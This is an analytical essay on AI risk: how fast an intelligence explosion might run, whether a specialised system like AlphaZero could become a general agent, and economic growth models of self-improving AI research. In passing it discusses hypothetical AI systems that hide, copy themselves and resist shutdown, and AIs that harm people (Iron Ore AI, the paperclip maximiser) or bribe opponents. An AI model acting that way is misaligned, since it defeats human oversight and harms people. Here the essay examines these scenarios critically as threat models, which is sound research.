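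Speed mainly affects the early checkpoints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress in a few years, with many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Parliaments, courts and safety researchers might not speed up to match. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of change. Researchers might also have to respond quickly to a warning sign they would otherwise have studied for a decade.

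Speed also matters because if one project's AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks, no rival has time to catch up. Thorstad argues that with slower growth, other projects can compete for power and people can learn from earlier systems. Anyone who predicts catastrophe without an explosion therefore has to explain more, including how less powerful machines could do so much damage. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is further off, safety research done now may also address the wrong kind of AI.

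Swoboda and colleagues expect the later checkpoints, by contrast, to fail because the machine hides, copies itself and fights back. It would do these things only if it had goals that a shutdown would frustrate. A tool that became superhuman in a single weekend would still stop when somebody switched it off, although its owners might do terrible things with it first. An intelligence explosion alone could therefore leave people without time to decide what to build, but only a general agent could prevent them from switching it off.

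### What can be settled from the armchair

Argument alone can rule out some bad inferences about growth, such as that every feedback loop runs away (Intel's did not) or that any limit on growth must be low. But it can't settle whether AI improvement explodes, because that depends on how large each gain is compared with the last, which is an empirical question about AI research.

Observing a few generations of self-improvement would also not show whether ability will keep growing without limit. If a lineage of machines gains 10 percent in ability every generation, it will eventually pass any given level. If its gains start at 10 percent but shrink by a tenth each time, it will never reach three times its starting ability. After three generations, the first lineage would be at 1.33 times its starting ability and the second at 1.30, and measurements of AI ability are rarely precise enough to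 distinguish the two.

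## Whether a specialised machine could turn itself into a general agent

Suppose runaway AI improvement makes a machine that was superhuman at one job vastly better at it. The rest of the argument for catastrophe applies only if the machine also acquires goals beyond that job. Jebari and Lundborg, who stressed techne, argue in their 2020 article that self-improvement could never give it such goals.

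The example in Jebari and Lundborg's title is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi better than any human. It learned by playing against itself with no meaningful human input, according to *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov credited it with a "superior understanding" of the games. Some people doubted at the time that its methods would work elsewhere, including the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who was not sure that the ideas behind it "generalize readily" (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Jebari and Lundborg make a claim about the program itself rather than those ideas. They think that however good AlphaZero gets at its games, it will never acquire a desire for anything outside them.

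Jebari and Lundborg posted a preprint in December 2019, and the journal *AI & Society* published a revised version in October 2020. The versions differ in a few places that affect the replies to the paper.

### Spontaneous and accidental emergence

The economist Robin Hanson and others have argued that people are unlikely to explicitly build general agency into AI. Anyone who accepts this and still fears a general agent has to explain how one could appear without anyone planning it. Jebari and Lundborg find two explanations in the literature.

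They use "spontaneous emergence" to mean a scenario in which a machine that is not a general agent becomes one as a by-product of getting better at optimising. They attribute this scenario to Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that agent-like behaviour can "emerge spontaneously", and they say it cannot happen.

In accidental emergence, the machine is a general agent from the start and its makers fail to notice. It has a broad goal but too little intelligence to pursue it effectively. As it learns more, it finds new ways to reach the goal, and some of them harm people. The paperclip maximiser is an example. Jebari and Lundborg consider accidental emergence unlikely, but say they will not defend that claim.

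So even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out the field's best-known example. It would still be useful, because it would refute the idea that any sufficiently clever machine eventually develops ambitions, whatever people built it to do.

### The argument from desires

The argument uses the belief-desire model of action, which goes back to Hume. In this model, better beliefs help an agent satisfy its desires, but beliefs alone, however detailed, cannot give it a desire.

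Jebari and Lundborg do not require consciousness for beliefs or desires. In the preprint, they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and attribute beliefs and desires to a thing whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The published version drops Dennett from its references and adds three classic papers on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. This suggests that they changed their stated theory of what a machine desire is, though both theories can count very simple machines as agents.

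An agent desires something if it is disposed to take "whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about" that thing. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to desire the salad, but the same hunger would lead it to go somewhere else if its beliefs were different.

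With these definitions in place, the argument has six steps.

1. *Action requires both beliefs and desires.* A machine with perfect knowledge and no desires would do nothing.

2. *An agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.* A dog is a general agent, since its desires guide it in many different situations. A thermostat is an extremely specialised one. People say that it wants to keep the room comfortable, but it won't close the blinds on a sunny day. Its only desire is to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a set value, and no further desire follows from that.

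3. *The world can correct beliefs but not desires.* Somebody who believes it is raining can look out of the window and find out. Looking out of the window can't show that they ought to want rain. Philosophers describe this as a difference in "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

4. *An agent left to itself therefore gets new desires only from desires it already has.* It may come to want rain because it wants its crops to grow.

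5. *A derived desire is never more productive than its source.* From the desire for a winning position, AlphaZero can derive the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. From the desire to move that pawn, it can't get back to the desire for a winning position.

6. *So a specialised agent cannot make itself general.* All its desires descend from narrow ones, and learning more will not widen them.

The paperclip maximiser would be a general agent, even though its goal sounds narrow, because the desire for as many paperclips as possible can motivate almost any behaviour. If the machine believes that beating AlphaZero at chess would lead to more paperclips, it will want to play chess. AlphaZero couldn't take up making paperclips in order to win at chess. Jebari and Lundborg add that AlphaZero doesn't even have the desire to win chess matches, because a machine with that desire and enough knowledge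 of the world would try to persuade people to play against it.

Their measure of diversity has a flaw. In a footnote, they count a set of situations as more diverse the more a randomly chosen member differs, on average, from the member most similar to it. This rightly stops a million chess positions from counting as a million kinds of situation. But if an agent that can act in a kitchen, a courtroom and a shipyard becomes able to act in a second, nearly identical one of each, the measured diversity drops sharply because every situation now has a near-twin, even though the agent can still do everything it could before. Neither the intuitive idea of productivity nor the argument depends on this formula.

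### Five objections in the article

Jebari and Lundborg answer five objections, and their answers show how much the argument depends on the AI of its time.

Jebari and Lundborg imagine Iron Ore AI, a machine that desires to produce pig iron from iron ore but has few beliefs and little intelligence. Its creators take it for a specialised agent. It works out that it could make more iron if it were more intelligent, so it improves itself. It then discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements and stop their inhabitants from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg agree that building such a machine would be reckless, but they argue that nobody is likely to build one by mistake, and that anyone who thinks existing AI resembles it is attributing broad desires to machines that have narrow ones. This is the accidental scenario again, and they leave a thorough case against it for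 another occasion.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark gives what he considers a simple example of a machine acquiring a goal of self-preservation. A computer steers a game character through a maze and scores points for rescuing sheep. A wolf can kill the character, and a dead character rescues no sheep, so the computer learns to avoid the wolf. Jebari and Lundborg answer that the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down earns the most points, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator in the same maze.

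They may well be right about a program trained on a single maze, but how a trained system behaves in a new situation depends on its training. A program that had practised in thousands of mazes with all sorts of predators might avoid an unfamiliar predator. Only an experiment, not the belief-desire model, could show whether it would.

General agents can evidently come from specialised ones, since evolution started with organisms that had very narrow desires, if any, and produced dogs and people. Jebari and Lundborg reply that natural selection acted on organisms from outside, much as a programmer would, and needed billions of years. They grant that an AI could become more general in this way without human involvement, but they call evolutionary computing notoriously slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it.

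The reply about outside forces is consistent with their argument. The reply about speed is weaker, because training a neural network, like evolution, is an outside process that shapes a system by keeping what works. Training AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, took only days.

Some AI systems learn from a penalty that is a little like pain, but Jebari and Lundborg argue that pain teaches animals more general lessons. A person who gets hurt learns to avoid a whole family of similar dangers. A program penalised for losing at chess is penalised only for that, and somebody would have to program in a new penalty before it could learn the video game Tetris.

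AlphaZero acts only inside a model of a board. The AI researcher Linda Linsefors suggested that a machine with desires about the real world might come to have new ones. A robotic lawn mower, for example, could learn that sticks jam it and then come to want the tree that drops them removed. Jebari and Lundborg think this credits the mower with a broader desire than it has. The Roomba vacuum cleaner's apparent desire for a clean floor is more like an instruction to turn at a random angle after bumping into an object. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose designs produce a great deal of useful behaviour from such simple rules.

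### Is AlphaZero superintelligent?

Shortly after the article appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a reply. He agreed that agency and intelligence are separate, but he rejected much of its terminology and its central claim about where desires come from.

One of Ngo's complaints is that the published article misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence by adding the word "its", so that the definition measures how well an agent achieves *its* goals. With that word added, Jebari and Lundborg can describe AlphaZero as superintelligent with regard to chess, a single skill, because it achieves its one goal better than any human. The original definition measures how well an agent can achieve goals in general, and AlphaZero does badly by that measure.

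Legg and Hutter's mathematical version makes the difference plain. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large class.

In this formula, an agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far. An environment is a rule that returns a new observation and a reward after each action. In their example, somebody tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

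V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in the environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The class includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment.

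Legg and Hutter apply this measure to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. It earns close to the maximum in chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about 10^−301 to the score. Deep Blue does badly everywhere else, so its total is very low. A crude program that records how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it earns some reward in many simple environments. Legg and Hutter also observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

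*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight. The choice of weights hardly matters for Deep Blue or AlphaZero, since either would score badly unless board games received most of the weight.

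Ngo allows that Jebari and Lundborg may have intended a new concept, intelligence relative to a given set of desires, but he thinks this would be a misuse of the word "intelligence". An agent whose only goal is never to do anything would succeed in almost every environment, so it would count as superintelligent relative to its goal even if it couldn't plan, remember or learn. A rock would be superintelligent if it had the goal of behaving like a rock. Adding that a superintelligence must outperform humans doesn't help, because humans get hungry, tired and bored, which makes them bad at doing nothing. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, the rock would collect reward only in environments that reward inaction or give reward regardless of what the agent does.

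Ngo is right about the word, but the mistake weakens the argument less than it seems to. The preprint doesn't cite Legg and Hutter. It defines intelligence as the ability to change the world to attain one's goals, and it makes the same argument about desires. The phrase "its goals" also has a precedent in the literature on AI risk. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, judges an agent by whether it can achieve "its goals in general situations". None of the six steps mentions intelligence, so they would be no stronger or weaker if Jebari and Lundborg had called AlphaZero "superhuman at chess".

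The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows positions that people judge better than the engine does. In one, a person quickly sees that the game is a draw. White has extra rooks, but they can't accomplish anything because Black never has to capture them and can move the king back and forth forever.

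The correction does make the example less relevant. AlphaZero shows that a machine can far exceed humans at one task without being a general agent, which nobody disputes. People who worry about superintelligence are thinking of a machine that is extremely capable at nearly everything. Whether such a machine could still lack broad desires is an open question, and a chess program can't help answer it.

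Much of the literature conflates the two properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines an agent's generality by its ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks, and does not mention what the agent is disposed to do. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objects that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed the mind of a rational agent pursuing its own utility. Jebari and Lundborg are right to insist on separating the two properties. Ngo agrees, and adds that this will require a better definition of intelligence than Legg and Hutter's.

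### Where the first desire comes from

Ngo's more serious objection is to step 4. If an agent can get new desires only from old ones, it is hard to see how it got its first. AlphaZero began as a network of random numbers with no tendency to win at anything. By the end of training it played to win, and no earlier desire had produced this desire to win.

Ngo thinks Jebari and Lundborg conflate two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can infer a new desire from one it already has, as when it wants rain because it wants crops. A desire can also come from a change to the system itself. Ngo's example is an AI trained to play the computer game StarCraft. It has no desires before training and desires to win afterwards, because the training algorithm has adjusted its internal numbers, not because the AI inferred that winning would be a good idea.

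The article is not entirely consistent about how an agent can acquire desires. Its abstract says that an agent can derive them from existing desires or acquire them through an external influence such as a programmer or natural selection, which would include training. But the argument itself, at least in the preprint, includes the unqualified claim that an agent can acquire a desire only from pre-existing desires. The abstract's version is the defensible one, and it limits the conclusion to what a machine can do to itself without outside help.

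It therefore matters what counts as outside the agent. Ngo points out that when a system is being trained, the agent can be described either as the part that chooses actions, which engineers call the policy and a separate optimiser modifies, or as the whole system, including the optimiser. Under the first description, something external installed the desire, which Jebari and Lundborg allow, but under the second, the same events count as the agent developing the desire internally, which they call impossible. Ngo concludes that the difference between spontaneous and accidental emergence reflects an arbitrary choice about where to draw the boundary of the agent.

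Ngo also considers that they could reply that a random policy plus an optimiser is already a general agent, because the optimiser can adapt the policy to so many circumstances. But then they have misread Bostrom. Bostrom warned about powerful search processes, programs that sift huge numbers of candidates for one that scores well, and Ngo notes that Bostrom's example is evolutionary search. If an optimiser is a general agent, then so is an evolutionary search, and Bostrom never described a general agent emerging from something that wasn't one. Ngo finds it a stretch to call either of them a general agent. He sees them as simple, blind processes that can produce general agents.

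The point about Bostrom seems to me decisive when one reads the sentence that Jebari and Lundborg quote in their own footnote.

Bostrom recommends creating agents on purpose instead of letting purposive behaviour emerge "haphazardly" from powerful search. He is warning engineers about what their training methods might produce and does not address whether a chess program could reason its way to broader goals.

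Part of the argument holds. AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for winning board games, and there is no reason to expect more of the same training to produce an interest in paperclips. But that is because of what the training rewarded and which situations it covered, not because of any general truth about desires.

### Narrow desires or narrow beliefs

Step 5, that a derived desire is never more productive than its source, is hard to deny as long as the derived desire remains a means, because the source then directs any behaviour that the derived desire directs. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of new goals arising this way. Some octopuses have learned that fish can help them hunt, and they may then set out to find fish first. Looking for fish is a new goal, but it is still part of hunting.

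The step fails when a means becomes an end. As *Creating Complex Goals* points out, nobody is born wanting to get rich, earn a PhD or collect followers on Instagram. Someone who first wants money for food may come to want it for its own sake, and pursue it in situations that have nothing to do with food. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that humans start with broad desires, so no narrow desire has become broad. They could also say that such a change isn't a derivation, because experience has altered the person. The second reply is fair, but in making it they would concede Ngo's point that there is another way to acquire desires.

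It is also hard to call AlphaZero's desire narrow. By the article's definition, an agent that desires a winning position is disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring one about. Suppose AlphaZero discovered that its opponent would play badly in return for a bribe. The bribed opponent would still make legal moves on the digital board, and AlphaZero would still reach a winning position, so if it had this desire, it would be disposed to offer the bribe. It doesn't offer one only because it knows nothing about bribes and has no means of offering them. If it had the knowledge and the means, its supposedly unproductive desire would start to direct behaviour well away from the board, and AlphaZero would turn out to have been a case of Iron Ore AI all along.

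One could instead say that AlphaZero has no desire about the outcome, only a mechanism for choosing moves. Ngo takes roughly this view of thermostats and vacuum cleaners. He sees no use in saying that a Roomba has the goal of following its instructions when one can simply say that its makers designed it to clean rooms. He regards this as mostly a dispute about words, but if narrow machines have no desires, the claim that narrow desires can't grow into broad ones doesn't apply to them.

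One reader of Ngo's reply still found the idea of productive desires useful. The reader compared a robot whose code makes it twitch with a robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it. The two robots might look identical for a while, but only the second has a reason to protect itself. Ngo answered that a scale from no goal to a full goal would capture the same contrast.

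Another, much harsher commenter complained that the article ignores imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying examples of behaviour, and mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one its trainers had in mind. The commenter also objected that the category of Iron Ore AI covers every awkward case, since any machine that turns out to have dangerous hidden agency counts as one, and the article offers no way to recognise one without running it. This seems right. Somebody worried about a new system would need to tell whether it was like AlphaZero or like Iron Ore AI, and the belief-desire model supplies no test for that.

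### Language models

The commenter's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, after the preprint but before the published article. Such a model learns to predict text written mostly by people, who have goals. Representing a negotiator's goals, for example, helps the model predict the next line in a record of a negotiation. The commenter suggested that a model could develop agency in this way because it helps with prediction.

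Jebari and Lundborg could answer that representing somebody else's desire is only a belief about that person. Engineers do build this kind of modelling into software agents that have explicit beliefs and desires. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys systems that infer the desires of other agents, including one in which a neural network, trained on beliefs and actions, replaces hand-written rules about desires. But a language model produces text by the same process that predicts it, so when it writes the negotiator's part, its representation of what the negotiator wants shapes what it does. By the preprint's standard, a system has a desire if saying so helps to predict its behaviour, so the model has the negotiator's desires while it plays the part. These desires may be shallow and short-lived, but they didn't come from any narrower desire that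 the model had before.

After learning from text, language models usually go through reinforcement learning. When this training uses human feedback, a single kind of reward applies to poems, computer programs and advice about a landlord, a far more diverse set of situations than a chessboard provides. The article's remarks about pain are badly out of date because they assume that each task needs its own penalty, so that a chess program can't learn Tetris until somebody reprograms it. If training can install desires at all, one would expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to install productive ones.

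So the argument doesn't apply to a language model in training, which falls under the concession that people can create general agents. The published version makes this concession more explicit. The preprint's abstract says only that general agency in AI "could in principle be created", while the published abstract adds "by human agents" and identifies self-improvement as the internal process it rules out. Training by a company's engineers is plainly creation by human agents, even if the engineers don't foresee the result. Experiments are needed to determine whether training gives models broad and stable desires.

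Companies can also set out to build a general agent deliberately. Hanson expected that nobody would, which made the two emergence scenarios interesting, but his expectation has not held up. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind project to train agents that can follow arbitrary instructions in any three-dimensional environment, and presents this as a key challenge on the way to general AI. An agent that reliably wants to do what its user asks has a very productive desire, because every new instruction gives it a new goal.

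People might also turn a narrower system into an agent because it advised them to. *Tools want to become agents* imagines an AI that only plans how best to use its owner's resources to reach some goal. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. The AI needs no wider desires of its own to recommend this. If the owner agrees, a human has created a general agent, as the article allows.

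The same gap appears during an intelligence explosion. Suppose a specialised AI desires only to raise the next model's scores on a set of tests, and does this by designing and running that model's training. If general agents do best on the tests, it will tend to produce one. It hasn't broadened its own desires, so its behaviour is consistent with all six steps. Its successor didn't derive any desires from it either, because training installed them from outside. Jebari and Lundborg count a human programmer as an external influence on a machine, and they give no reason to treat a machine programmer differently.

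Jebari and Lundborg think their analysis is good news, because if general agents don't arise by themselves, people can realistically monitor AI development and limit the creation of such agents. That is plausible while people decide what each new system is trained to do. Once AI systems make most of those decisions, anyone who wants to prevent general agents will have to monitor the training that machines design for other machines.

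## Growth models of self-improving AI

For AI progress to run away, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. Philosophers could not say whether it would, but economists have long studied the similar question of how much extra research it takes to keep crop yields or computer chips improving at a steady pace. Their models express the condition for runaway progress as a number.

The returns to research effort, usually written r, measure how many times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find is already part of r, since a field that has used up its easy ideas has a low r.

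### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far. By the definition of r, and with suitable units,

S = E^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to S:

dE/dt = kS

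where k is a constant. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E. Since E equals S^(1/r), this gives

growth rate of S = r × kS / S^(1/r) = rk × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

The same result follows without calculus. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But there are now twice as many researchers, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or 89 percent, as long. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

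| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time this takes if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | never | never |
| 1.0 | the same | never | never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 20 | about 4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | about 7 | about 19 months |

At r = 1.2, software efficiency must double twenty times, an increase of about a million times, before the explosion becomes dramatic. The other accelerating case needs only seven doublings, which make software 128 times as efficient. The explosion at r = 1.2 is therefore much more likely to reach some limit on how good software can get before it becomes dramatic.

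Even with r below 1, there could be a burst of very fast progress. Suppose r is 0.8, but automation suddenly multiplies the research workforce by a hundred. Progress becomes a hundred times faster and then slows with every doubling. It would take about 26 doublings to fall back to the old pace, and those doublings would take a little over two years instead of thirteen. So r mainly determines whether acceleration sustains itself. The size of the initial jump also matters, and depends on how many AI researchers the existing chips can run.

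### Why the models concentrate on software

The equations above describe only the software feedback loop, one of three that Forethought identifies. The other two are better chip designs and more chips. The software loop is potentially the fastest, because it doesn't have to wait for factories. It would also be harder to govern. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that many proposed regulations track hardware, and tracking hardware would reveal little if software alone were making AI more powerful.

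Leaving out hardware also makes an explosion harder to get in the model than it may be in reality. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add economic loops, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates under their condition if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out by itself but accelerate if economic loops added 0.4, though the economic loops would probably be slower.

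### How researchers estimate the returns

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, though neither rate is easy to measure. For example, if effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency doubles every eight, r is 1.5.

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less computing an AI system needs to match an older system's score. Forethought collected several such estimates. For image recognition, the computing needed to train a system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell.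 Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running efficiency, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these with other published estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. Tadepalli's own estimate differs from most of the others because it gives the most weight to the efficiency of running AI rather than training it. Running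 efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
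| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether progress would accelerate or fade. The true uncertainty is larger than the ranges indicate, because they account for little of the possible error in the measurements. For example, a count of papers about language leaves out the computer vision research that led to an important component of modern language models. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than in the part that researchers counted, the true r is higher than the estimate.

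Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers after late 2022. They put annual growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing and 0.85 for staff, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 is one doubling a year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96, compared with the nearly 1.9 they got for the same technology by counting papers.

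### A year of progress in five weeks

The most prominent use of these estimates is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its more than twenty authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

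The growth models begin with an estimate of the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

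Chan and colleagues take their r of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill. They conclude that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

The date comes from a slightly richer equation than the one above, with an extra parameter, λ, for how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists normally assume that λ is 1 or less, since researchers duplicate each other's work. In this version, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)). The condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds 1, but λ affects how quickly growth accelerates.

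Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and an r of about 1.39. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 and takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

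The weak point is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimate, call such values unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate λ precisely, though they hope that r is more reliable. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and a sudden workforce of millions would presumably make even the first doubling much quicker. I would treat the year and a half as an illustration of what r > 1 could mean, not as a forecast.

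Chan and colleagues note that estimates of r may be too high because software and computing power grew together, and some apparent software gains may have depended on bigger computers. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Eventually, r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

They also discuss obstacles that r doesn't capture. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can partly replace that text by generating its own attempts and checking whether they work, but in biology it may have to wait for slower laboratory results. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. A separate model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome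 such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks would cause them.

They conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that the gains from automation had not yet reached the necessary threshold. They tentatively extrapolate recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people months. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and to develop ways to limit how far capabilities can rise in a given period.

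### When chips hold researchers back

AI researchers need chips to think, and they also need chips for experiments. An automated company could find itself with millions of brilliant researchers waiting in line to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists write it as σ and use it in a formula for research output:

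output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and the two have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, so that chips and researchers substitute poorly, the formula simplifies to

output = 1 / (½/K + ½/L)

One unit of each gives an output of 1. Ten times as many researchers raise output to 1.82, a hundred times as many to 1.98, and infinitely many only to 2. If σ is 2 instead, a hundred times as many researchers raise output about thirtyfold.

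A limit of this kind stops an explosion at any ordinary value of r, because adding AI researchers, however many, can increase research only up to a point. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, progress can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r exceeds 1.

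At exactly 1, the formula changes, and r must be multiplied by the researchers' share of the weight. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is about a third, which would cut their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and put all their central estimates below 1. The same evidence can therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on an assumption about chips.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so a company that could easily substitute one for the other should have bought much more computing per researcher. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. This suggests that good researchers could make progress with few chips, so a limited supply of chips may do little to slow AI development.

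But researchers may need experiments on nearly the same scale as the largest models, and those models kept growing. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model needs a hundred times as much. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing, chips and researchers looked like near-perfect complements, with a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

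The two results disagree because they depend on different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to salaries. Raw computing became cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as one would expect if it could replace researchers. Companies also spent a larger share on full-scale experiments even though these became more expensive, which would fit if they had no alternative.

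Neither result deserves much confidence, partly because there were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The second calculation is supposed to measure the number of full-scale experiments, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second result badly wrong. The first result is also less robust than it looks. In one check that calculates chip prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial threshold.

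Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, a very different split from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. They also cite evidence that improvements in algorithms have been larger for big models than for small ones. If this pattern is unavoidable, better algorithms will deliver less when the supply of chips stops growing. If it only reflects what companies chose to work on while their supply of chips was growing, researchers with a fixed supply could look for a different kind of improvement.

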